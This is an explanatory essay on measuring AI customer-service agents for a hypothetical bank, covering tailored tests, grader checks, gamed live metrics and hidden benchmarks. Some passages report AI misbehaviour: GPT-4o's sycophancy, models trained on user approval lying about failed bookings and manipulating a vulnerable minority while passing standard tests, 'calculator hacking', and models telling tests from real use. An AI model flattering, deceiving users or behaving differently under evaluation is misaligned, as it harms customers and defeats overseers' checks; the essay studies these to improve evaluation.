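| The measured event is not the quality claimed | Reviewers judge the refund and the explanation; a lack of complaints does not count as success |
| Counts have no denominator | The bank reports errors per 1,000 requests, separately for each type of request |
| The test covers different conditions from the claim | The result applies to personal accounts and to the two languages tested |
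| The records miss some events | Reviewers also read random conversations about which nobody complained |
| Someone with an interest in the result controls the evidence | The bank keeps the logs and answers, and an outsider can inspect them |

This contract would not support a claim that the agent is better than another bank's, or any claim about business accounts, even if they later use the same software. The idea is still conceptual, and Lin and colleagues have not tested whether contracts lead to better decisions. But writing one takes little work, and the bank has to do it before launch because it can't recover information it never logged.

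### Describe the setting

People who know how refunds work in practice should help decide what to measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for this. The evaluators first collect documents and identify who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by its results. They then interview these people, group their concerns, and turn each concern into something observable. They record the workflow, the constraints, the open questions and the evidence needed to answer them in a "Context Brief".

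One example is a hypothetical railway company that uses AI to rank job applicants. Managers worry that staff rely too much on the tool, so the evaluation brief lists over-reliance as a quality to measure, based on how often staff override the ranking. It also gives a possible cause, which is that recruiters are short of time and may trust whoever appears at the top. Testing the ranking model by itself would not reveal this, so someone has to observe the recruiters at work.

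The bank has a similar problem with claims above $200. The agent passes these to staff with a summary, and a busy employee may approve whatever the summary suggests. If so, the bank's test on small refunds misses some of the agent's influence on large ones. To measure that influence, the bank could have some staff decide a set of old claims with the summary and others decide the same claims without it.

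Holmes and colleagues suggest using language models to summarise written policies, but people usually reveal informal workarounds only in conversation. They acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills for such interviews or have poor records, and that office politics can limit what people will say. Their railway example is invented, so it shows how the process would run but not whether the process improves an evaluation.

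### Define a good answer

The bank's first metric checked only the amount paid, so it would miss some of the failures in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work. In these failures, the total balance is correct, but the wrong person has received the money or nobody has given the required approval.

The bank could divide the quality of an answer into four parts:

- **Decision:** the right person receives the right amount.
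- **Procedure:** the agent checks the customer's identity and obtains any approval it needs.
- **Explanation:** what the agent tells the customer is true and includes everything that affects the claim.
- **Understanding:** the customer knows what will happen next.

The medical trial is the reason for the last item. A correct explanation doesn't help a customer who misses the sentence about sending in a form by Friday. The bank can check for this by asking a sample of customers what they have to do next and comparing their answers with the correct ones.

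Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately. If the bank averaged their scores, clear explanations could make up for payments to the wrong person. The bank should also avoid testing skills that the job doesn't require. For example, an agent that decides correctly but writes "$35.00" where the scoring code expects "35" has made no mistake that matters to a customer.

### Sample real cases, including rare ones

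*τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced τ-Banking, a public test of a similar job, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a fictional bank and has to find the rules in 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) put the best published results at around 25% on a single attempt, and about 40% when the agent received the necessary documents at the start. This suggests that finding the right rule is only part of the difficulty. τ-Banking can't show how an agent will handle the rules of the bank that deploys it, or how often that bank's customers ask for each kind of refund.

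For that, the bank needs a sample of its own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such a sample. Its researchers draw random conversations from a recent model's live use, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will reply badly after release.

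To predict whether a given kind of bad behaviour would become more or less common after release, they compared these forecasts with ones based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which also come from real users but which OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample got the direction right 92% of the time, and those from the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding failures.

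A random sample will miss rare failures, however. If a fault affects a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 requests, a test with 500 requests has only a 39% chance of including it. The bank would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance.

The bank can partly solve this by sampling important types of request more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose live requests have the same mix as the bank's first test, with one disputed payment for every nine fee requests. With only 50 disputed payments in the test, the agent's 40% success rate on them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the bank tests 300 fee requests and 200 disputed payments instead, the margin falls to about 7 points. It can then estimate the overall rate as

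0.9 × fee success rate + 0.1 × disputed-payment success rate.

With the earlier rates of 98% and 40%, the overall estimate is still 92.2%. It becomes slightly more precise, because the agent's results on fee requests vary so little that 300 of them are enough.

Some attacks may not appear in the records. Fraud specialists can write test cases for these, and the bank should report the results separately because it doesn't know how often such attacks will happen. It should also record what its sample leaves out. OpenAI's sample excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons. If the bank did the same, its sample would miss every disputed payment for which the customer sent a screenshot.

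The test system also has to behave like the real one. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Differences between the test system and the live one seem to have caused most of their largest errors, and changes in what users asked mattered less. The bank therefore needs a copy of its account software that reproduces the original's delays and error messages.

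Replaying real requests should also make a model less likely to behave differently than it does in real use. When a model was asked to tell tests from real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests. The replayed conversations looked much more like ordinary traffic.

### Write the scoring rule and test it

Before using the scoring rule to evaluate agents, the bank should test it on answers whose quality it already knows. These can include correct refunds with unusual wording, well-written replies with a wrong amount, and the output of an agent that does nothing useful. If 300 of the 500 requests deserve no refund, an agent that refuses everyone scores 60% under the bank's first metric, so the bank would know to treat 60% as the baseline.

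A trial like this also allows the bank to correct the score. Suppose the grader passes 98% of correct answers and mistakenly passes 40% of wrong ones. If a is the agent's true success rate, the observed score is

0.98a + 0.40(1 − a).

An observed 92% therefore means a true rate of about 89.7%, just below the bank's 90% threshold. The correction assumes that the new agent makes the same kinds of mistakes as the answers in the trial, so the bank should repeat the trial when it changes models.

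Human graders need a check as well. The bank can follow METR and mix in old decisions that everyone considered correct, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers reject a fifth of these, the refund policy may be too ambiguous for any agent to satisfy all the reviewers. Agreement among graders is reassuring, but *Bank-World* notes that it does not establish that a grade is correct, since several reviewers can misunderstand the policy in the same way.

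The bank may also want to know whether the agent is consistent. τ-Banking counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed four times in a row only 66% of the time. At the bank, customers with identical claims would often get different answers.

### Compare the score with later outcomes

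A tailored test is still a proxy until someone compares its results with what happens in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) observes that people rarely make this comparison for public benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well results on one set of tasks predict the order of agents on another, but this proposal still needs testing.

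OpenAI's procedure is a good model. The researchers finalised their grading instructions and recorded their forecasts before looking at the live results, then graded live conversations with the same instructions. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 they also tried a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases.

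The bank should make the same comparison. If it replaces its model with a slightly newer version, last month's error rate may predict next month's as accurately as an expensive new test would. The test is more valuable when the bank expects a large change, such as a new model family or the first launch.

Before launch, the bank could predict 20 errors per 1,000 fee requests and 600 per 1,000 disputed payments, in line with the earlier results. Three months later, reviewers would grade a random sample of live conversations by the same rule and check the grades against corrected payments, confirmed fraud and upheld complaints. With only one agent, the bank has too little data for a meaningful correlation, but it can see which types of request it misjudged. Customers and vendors can manipulate some of these live signals, so a low complaint rate alone is weak confirmation.

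If the same grading rule finds far more errors in live use than in the test, the problem is probably in the sample or the test system. If the error rates match but customers still lose money, the bank should reconsider its definition of a good answer.

### The costs of a tailored measure

Small samples limit what the bank can conclude. If two agents each score about 92% on separate sets of 500 requests, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The bank can narrow that margin by giving both agents the same requests, but it still shouldn't pay much extra for a one-point lead. A small business with 50 requests could learn more from reading every answer than from calculating a percentage.

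The result is also hard to compare with anyone else's. If the agent gets 85%, the bank can't tell whether the requests are difficult or the agent is weak. Running the same agent on a public test such as τ-Banking gives the bank a rough reference point. Companies could share a method while keeping their own cases. *AlphaEval* (2026) describes a standard procedure for turning companies' requirements into automatic tests and uses it to build 94 tasks. The best configuration averaged 64.41 on them. A shared procedure makes tests easier to inspect, though two companies' scores would still reflect different work.

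The bank's own records can contain past mistakes. If staff used to reject valid claims from customers who wrote poor English, an agent that copies those decisions will score well. The records also leave out customers who gave up before filing a claim. The bank should have people who can't see the original decisions judge some of the old claims again under the written policy. It should also ask customer groups which problems go unreported.

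The hardest problem to avoid is a conflict of interest. The people who know most about a system are often the ones whose work is being evaluated, which Lin and colleagues describe as a tension between access and independence. Waymo had the mileage data needed for a fair comparison of crashes, but it also had a stake in the result. OpenAI's forecasts likewise depend on conversations that outsiders can't see. Excluding such companies would often make a good evaluation impossible, so Lin and colleagues recommend open methods, outside audits and, where possible, independent replication.

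Keeping the vendor away from the answers does not fully solve the bank's problem, because the manager who chose the agent may also want it to pass. The bank can put its complaints department in charge of the test and have that department set the claim, the threshold and the scoring rule before anyone sees a result. An outside auditor could then regrade a random sample of the answers, including some that passed.

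## How are measures taken from live use gamed?

Once the agent is live, the bank can count, for example, how many customers give a thumbs-up, contact the bank again or finish without help from staff. These figures come from customers with real problems, so they avoid much of the mismatch between a test and the actual work. But a vendor can change how customers react without solving more of their problems. Live data has misled even companies that have huge amounts of it.

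### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and for the GPT-4o update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This early assessment doesn't separate the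 effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, in which some users got the update and the rest kept the old version, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

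The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the model's training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The testers judged for themselves how the model should behave, so they could notice a problem that users rewarded. Still, "slightly off" is vague, and a company that stopped every release over such a remark would also stop some good ones.

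OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The bank could likewise have reviewers read the conversations that customers gave a thumbs-down, without paying the vendor for a high approval rate.

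### Training on users' approval

Experiments from the previous year had produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it to give more of the answers the users liked and fewer of those they disliked. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations, covering therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

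The booking assistant is the most similar to the bank's agent. Its booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to give bad feedback when the assistant told them about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In all four settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

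In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Similarly, an agent that misled 2% of the bank's customers would lower the bank's average by at most two points. But a random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten of those customers, so reviewers who read the sample might find the problem.

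The obvious remedies worked only partly. In the therapy setting, adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour in some settings. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

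The study involved no real people, and its models are small by current standards. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. GPT-4o provided evidence from real use for the mildest part of the result, the drift towards agreement. OpenAI's accounts give no sign that it singled out vulnerable users. GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave out known obstacles looks a little like the booking assistant's failure to mention the error, but could have a different cause.

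### A fault that raised Bing's revenue

A live measure can also reward a bad product when nobody has tried to game it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's Bing search engine in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success.

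To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The experimenters decide how many users see each version, so the number of users can't show which version is better. Queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, is ambiguous. More queries may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. Sessions per user has a clearer meaning, because satisfied people come back. The researchers made it a key part of the measure they used to judge experiments.

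Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. After a fault, they each have 9.6 sessions with 2.3 queries per session. The total rises by 10.4% to 22,080, although people are coming back less often. These invented figures show how a total can rise while the factor that matters falls.

The bank can't simply copy sessions per user. People probably return to a search engine because they like it, but a customer who returns to a refund agent probably still has a problem. The measure can also be gamed, for instance by sending reminders or spreading one task over two visits. The method is more useful to the bank than the measure, because to apply it the bank has to ask what would make each factor rise. Kohavi and colleagues also warn against any measure that is easy to improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business.

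### Paying for resolved conversations

Several vendors of customer-service agents now charge for each conversation that the agent resolves. HubSpot has charged $0.50 since April 2026, Intercom charges $0.99 for its agent Fin, and Salesforce charges $2 for its Help Agent. This has an advantage over paying for every conversation, because the buyer usually pays nothing when the agent fails and a person has to take over. The size of that advantage depends largely on how the contract defines "resolved".

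According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" (formerly "soft"). Under Fin's terms for use with other companies' software, 24 hours of silence after an answer counts as a resolution. Both sets of terms state that the buyer pays even if a customer leaves frustrated with the answer.

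Intercom's billing rules include some protections. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if the customer ignores a clarifying question. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But under one setting, Fin collects information before it hands over a customer who has asked for a person. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved. Under the terms for other companies' software, a conversation doesn't count as resolved if the customer has asked for a person.

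Salesforce announced its Help Agent with a promise not to charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but the detailed rules are less generous. Martin obtained them from Prasad Raje, who leads the product, and reports them in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. To count as resolved, a conversation must have at least two turns of messages and no explicitly negative final feedback. The customer must also either not have asked for a person or have given explicitly positive final feedback. A customer who stops replying therefore counts as a success after two hours in a text chat or ten minutes on a call. When asked about people who close the tab and go to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

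Silence is hard to interpret. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an AI system for buying advice. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant afterwards. In the other 18, nobody clearly reported buying the product or giving up on it. The study therefore treats all 67 outcomes as unknown. An evaluator could have called most of these conversations successful by counting silence as success, or called them all failures by requiring a confirmed purchase.

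Suppose 1,000 of the bank's customers dispute a payment, and the agent helps 400 of them. Of the other 600, 500 ask for a person and 100 give up. The vendor earns $0.99 for each customer who leaves without asking for more help, so it receives $495 for 500 "resolutions". The vendor then makes the option to reach a person harder to find, so only 200 customers ask for one and 400 give up. It now earns $792 for 800 "resolutions". Its income has risen by 60%, but the agent still helps only 400 customers, and 300 more give up than before.

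This can happen unintentionally if the vendor keeps whichever version of the agent gets the most resolutions. Companies can make the same mistake with their own reports. Workato's *AgentX Support* defines the self-service rate as the share of conversations not handed over to a human agent, so an AI agent that never hands anyone over would score 100%.

Buyers can game the contract too. Intercom charges $0.99 when a procedure the buyer set up ends in a handover to a person, but nothing when an account-wide rule triggers the handover. A bank could pay less by moving the handover instruction from a procedure to an account-wide rule, with no difference to its customers.

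A resolution rate can also rise because the vendor redefines it. In May 2026 Zendesk began to separate "verified" resolutions, which have further signs of a satisfactory outcome, from "contained" ones, which the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the headline rate used to include only verified resolutions but now includes both. If 300 out of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 200 are contained, the rate rises from 30% to 50%. Zendesk told customers to expect a rise, still charges only for verified resolutions, and has recalculated up to two years of past figures. But a manager who compares the new rate with an old printed report would see a rise that came only from the new definition. Zendesk's *Automated resolution rate* advises companies to exclude contained conversations in which the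 user gives up.

### Stricter definitions of success

Vendors and researchers have tried several other ways to decide whether an agent has helped, all of which add information but can be gamed.

| Evidence of success | What it adds | How the figure could rise without more help |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | The customer's own view | The agent asks only when the chat has gone well |
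| An AI judge reads the conversation | A verdict on silent customers | The agent writes convincing answers or makes false promises |
| The customer doesn't return within seven days | Failures that appear after the chat | The agent delays bad news, or the company becomes harder to contact |
| Experts read a random sample | Errors that customers can't recognise | The vendor learns what these experts tend to overlook |

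Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handover and a favourable verdict from an AI judge for a resolution. Zendesk also uses a language model to check conversations. Such a model can spot an answer that ignores the question, but Zendesk's model evaluates only the text of the conversation. If the bank's agent writes "I have refunded your $35" and the payment fails, the text won't show the failure. The bank should therefore also check the account for the refund.

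Richpanel, another vendor, counts a resolution only if the customer got a correct answer or the requested action, the AI closed the conversation, no human agent replied, and the conversation did not reopen within seven days. This is much stricter than counting silence. But a customer may phone or start a new chat instead of reopening the old one, so the bank would have to link contacts across all its channels. Seven days is also too short for disputed payments. An AI agent that falsely promises a refund "within ten working days" would pass the seven-day check, because the customer has no reason to complain for two weeks.

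A large experiment at Alibaba shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 customer-service chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Human agents handled most of them. In 43% of the chats, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days, so a chat often ended without solving the problem. Customers rated only 17% of the chats.

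Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent on simple requests, while the rest handled every chat themselves. The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on repeat contacts, but it substantially lowered customers' ratings for the simple requests. A company could therefore conclude that the agent was about as good as a person or clearly worse, depending on whether it looked only at repeat contacts or only at ratings. Neither measure is conclusive, because most customers gave no rating and some who didn't return may have given up.

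The experiment also suggests that late handovers lower the quality of service. Workers usually preserved quality when Alibaba's software passed them a chat because the AI couldn't solve the problem. But when the software passed them a chat because the customer was already frustrated, they sent fewer messages and did less to look for a solution, and quality fell. A vendor that earns nothing from a handover has a reason to let its agent try once more, which could leave more customers frustrated before a worker takes over.

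Reporting two measures together can expose some gaming. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. They note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to people, but this lowers the self-service rate, the share of requests that the AI handles alone. Nubank's agent for card deliveries improved on both measures in a large A/B test, which shifting hard cases to staff would not have achieved. Its satisfaction score, from a survey straight after the conversation, rose by 37 percentage points compared with earlier versions of the agent, and its self-service rate rose by 29 points.

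The comparison with staff is less reliable. The agent's satisfaction score was still 10 points below that of Nubank's human experts, but those experts receive the cases the AI couldn't handle, so the real gap could be larger.

Expert review can show whether more automation comes with worse advice. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts checked 747 support interactions for errors and found at least one in 9.3% of those handled by a newly trained agent, compared with 25.9% in the control group. Most of the improvement came from fewer actions unrelated to the customer's needs. In the weeks after launch, the share of work the agent handled automatically rose from 80.8% to between 84.4% and 87.8%. This is an improvement only if the error rate stayed low, so the experts would need to keep reviewing conversations as the agent handles more of them.

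### Checking a quick measure against later outcomes

Fraud and lost customers can take months to show up, so the bank needs a quick measure and evidence that improving it also improves the later outcome.

A correlation in past data is not enough, as the example of the follow-up messages showed, so the bank has to find out what happens when it changes the agent. It can do this in four steps:

1. Choose the later outcome in advance, such as the money lost to wrong refunds after 90 days.
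2. Randomly assign customers to the old or new version and record which one they get.
3. Measure the difference between the groups on the quick measure, and after 90 days on the later outcome.
4. Repeat this for several changes and see whether the two differences usually point the same way.

Past faults can add to this evidence with little extra work. If the agent once quoted the wrong fees for a week, the bank can look up how its measures changed that week. If the resolution rate rose during the fault, it would be a poor basis for paying the vendor.

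Companies often don't check whether their live measures track lasting benefit to customers. Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between Nubank's tests on simulated conversations and its live results, which is useful because the tests are much faster. But the live results they emphasise are the self-service rate and satisfaction straight after the conversation. Both are short-term measures, so the correlation doesn't show whether customers were better off months later.

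Even a thorough check can go out of date once people start to optimise the measure. In the earlier example, the vendor at first counted 500 customers as resolved, and the agent had really helped 400 of them, or 80%. Suppose the bank confirms this by phoning a random sample. The vendor then hides the option to reach a person, which affects who falls silent, and reports 800 resolutions. If the bank still relies on the 80%, it will believe that the agent helped 640 people, when the true number is still 400 and the share has fallen to 50%.

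The bank can discover this by phoning a new sample. With 100 answers each time, a drop from 80% to 50% would be far too large to be explained by chance, although people who don't answer the phone may differ from those who do. The bank should repeat the check on a fixed schedule and whenever the vendor changes the model, the payment terms or the way customers reach staff. It should keep the answers out of the agent's training, or the check will lose its independence, as the A/B test of GPT-4o did.

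Later outcomes are imperfect targets too. OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction should reduce the appeal of empty flattery, but someone who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time. Long-term results also arrive after the vendor has replaced the version they apply to. The bank can partly deal with this by keeping a small random group of customers on an older version for six months, if that version is still safe, and comparing their losses and complaints with everyone else's.

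## Do hidden, random or renewed tests prevent gaming?

The bank keeps the answers from its phone survey out of the agent's training so that they remain an independent check. An evaluator can protect a test similarly, by withholding something the developer would need in order to prepare. With a private test, the evaluator withholds the tasks. With a random test, the developer may know all the possible tasks but not which ones will be chosen. A renewed test changes so often that the next tasks don't exist yet when the developer trains the model. These defences work well against memorising answers but much less well against practising the type of task. Whether they can also push developers to improve skills that a test leaves out depends largely on what the developers believe.

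### What the defences withhold

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which use private question sets. It lists a model only the first time the model's developer encounters the questions. Taken strictly, this rule gives each developer one attempt per set, so Scale AI needs a steady supply of new questions. It introduced 15 new benchmarks in 2025, according to *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025).

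The rule matters because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a developer can store every question it receives, unlike a person sitting an exam, who remembers only some of them. The organisers of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the benchmark. This is true for the first test, but the developer could train its next model on the questions it stored.

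Chatbot Arena comes close to a random test because its users write the questions. Developers can't know exactly what users will ask, though they can train on past conversations, as Bansal and Maini (2025) note in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*.

LiveBench is a renewed test with questions on mathematics, coding and four other areas. Its developers replace all the questions every six months and delay releasing the newest ones, according to *LiveBench*. They first called the benchmark "contamination-free" but later changed this to the more accurate ["contamination-limited"]().

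*LiveBench* takes its questions from recent sources, but each set still ages between updates. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a way to automate renewal. A program cuts recent research papers into passages, and the models put passages in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next. This makes new tests easy to produce, but limits them to skills that suit those formats.

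New questions can clearly expose memorisation. Truong and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

It is harder to stop developers from training models on the type of task a test uses. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and training tasks may closely resemble the hidden ones. The newer models that led on MMLU had mostly become better at multiple choice, so they would probably have had the same advantage on a secret multiple-choice test. Four private benchmarks also saturated much like public ones, which suggests that secrecy doesn't keep a test useful forever.

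### A game between evaluator and developer

Secrecy might achieve something more ambitious, which is to make developers work on skills that the evaluator cannot test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this possibility with a game between one evaluator and one developer. The evaluator wants good average performance on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by their importance, but knows only some of them. The game has three steps:

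1. The evaluator announces how it will score a model and how it will choose the tasks.
2. The developer, knowing these rules, chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's reward.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer chooses the model that does best on them. Truong and colleagues prove that this can go wrong whenever the set is incomplete, because a missing task could matter a great deal and a different model could do best on it. The missing task doesn't affect the score, so the developer has no reason to choose that model.

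Suppose the bank's customers care equally about fees, disputed payments and account security, but the bank tests only the first two. The vendor has one unit of effort to divide among the three, and its performance on each is the square root of the effort it puts in.

| What the vendor believes | Effort on fees, disputes and security | Average performance on all three |
|---|---|---|
| The bank tests only fees and disputes | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.47 |
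| There is a 10% chance that the test is about security | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.52 |
| All three subjects are equally likely | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.58 |

Even a 10% suspicion recovers more than 40% of the lost performance. The square root exaggerates this effect because it makes the first bit of effort on a neglected skill unusually valuable.

In this example, the vendor prepares for a security test because it thinks the bank might have one, although the bank never does. A random draw would not have this effect by itself. A vendor that knew the bank's whole collection would expect the same average score from a random draw as from a published test of everything in it, so it would again gain nothing by working on security. The effect depends on the vendor not knowing what the collection leaves out.

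Truong and colleagues also prove that the evaluator's loss from a random one-task test is at most

4B × TV.

B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights the developer believes the tasks have and their true weights. In the table's middle row, the developer believes the weights are 45%, 45% and 10%, while the true weights are a third each, so TV is 0.23. With B = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.93 on the loss, while the actual loss is only 0.06.

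### What repeated tests reveal

A developer learns from every round. Suppose the evaluator shows k tasks per round, there are F tasks in all, and the developer has seen m = kt tasks after t rounds. If the developer knows all F tasks and its initial beliefs match their importance, the evaluator's loss is at most

4B × m / (m + F).

The fraction is the weight the developer gives to what it has seen rather than to its initial beliefs. With k = 10 and F = 1,000, this weight is 200/1,200, or 0.17, after 20 rounds and 0.5 after 100 rounds.

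These figures are upper limits on lost performance, not forecasts. No loss can be larger than B, so the formula stops being informative once the fraction passes a quarter, in round 34. A tighter version of the same argument replaces the 4 with a 2 and stays informative until round 100.

The evaluator can slow the leak by showing fewer tasks, at the price of a noisier score. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the trade-off looks like this:

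| Tasks shown per round | Standard error of the score (points) | Fraction after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.67 |

The bank can't sensibly apply a 90% threshold to a score with a standard error of 9 points. Giving competing agents the same random tasks would make their comparison less noisy but wouldn't make either score a better estimate of overall performance. The Ladder wouldn't help either, because it limits what contestants learn from their scores, and here they learn from the tasks.

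### Correcting blind spots

A vendor that has seen ten rounds of questions about fees and disputes can guess what the eleventh will cover, even if every question is new. The evaluator therefore has to change the mix of subjects as well as the questions.

In the model, the evaluator finds a neglected subject before each round and gives it, along with similar subjects, a share ρ of the test. The larger the gap in coverage, the more likely the evaluator is to find it. What the developer learned from earlier rounds gradually goes out of date, so its useful observations never exceed k/ρ. With k = 10 and ρ = 10%, the limit is 100 observations, and the fraction levels off at 100/1,100, or 0.09. If the evaluator didn't correct the test, the fraction would approach 1.

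Truong and colleagues suggest finding the gaps through incident reports, audits of coverage and comparisons of how models rank on different parts of the test. They show that complaints could guide the evaluator well if users try a broad range of tasks and complain more about worse failures. A bank can't count on the second condition, because a customer whom the agent locks out of an account will complain at once, while one whose details it revealed to a stranger may never find out.

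Correction can also be slow. Stanford's HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, although researchers were publishing hundreds a year.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A statistical model reduced the differences between questions to eight underlying skills. They simulated an evaluator who knew 90 of 400 tasks, covering four of the skills.

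In a single round, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best possible result under the random test. Under the published test, it never got beyond what a test of the evaluator's four skills could reward, however many tasks the evaluator published. Over 200 rounds without correction, losses grew, and grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With correction rates of 10% or 20%, losses rose at first and then fell.

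The losses from leakage were small. In the runs plotted round by round, they stayed near or below 0.006, compared with a best result of around 0.5 for the evaluator. Across a wider map of settings, even the worst losses averaged only a few hundredths per round. With 32 tasks per round, the fraction in the formula reaches 0.94 by the end. The paper's rule for choosing the number of tasks was not very accurate. It gave about 10 when the best number in the simulation was 3, and about 12 when the best was 34, although in the second case many other choices did almost as well.

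The simulation uses real answers only to map the skills. The simulated developer is designed to follow the theory's assumptions, so the results can't show whether a real company would respond to a secret test by training more broadly.

### Does the argument hold outside the model?

The result about published tests is a worst case, proving that some missing task could make a fixed test fail but not that a typical published test fails badly. If the missing skill improves along with the tested ones, the developer may still end up with a good model. For example, an agent that learns to read disputed payments more carefully may also get better at spotting a stolen account. The agreement between benchmarks after equal preparation suggests that many skills improve together, though a bank should not assume this for security.

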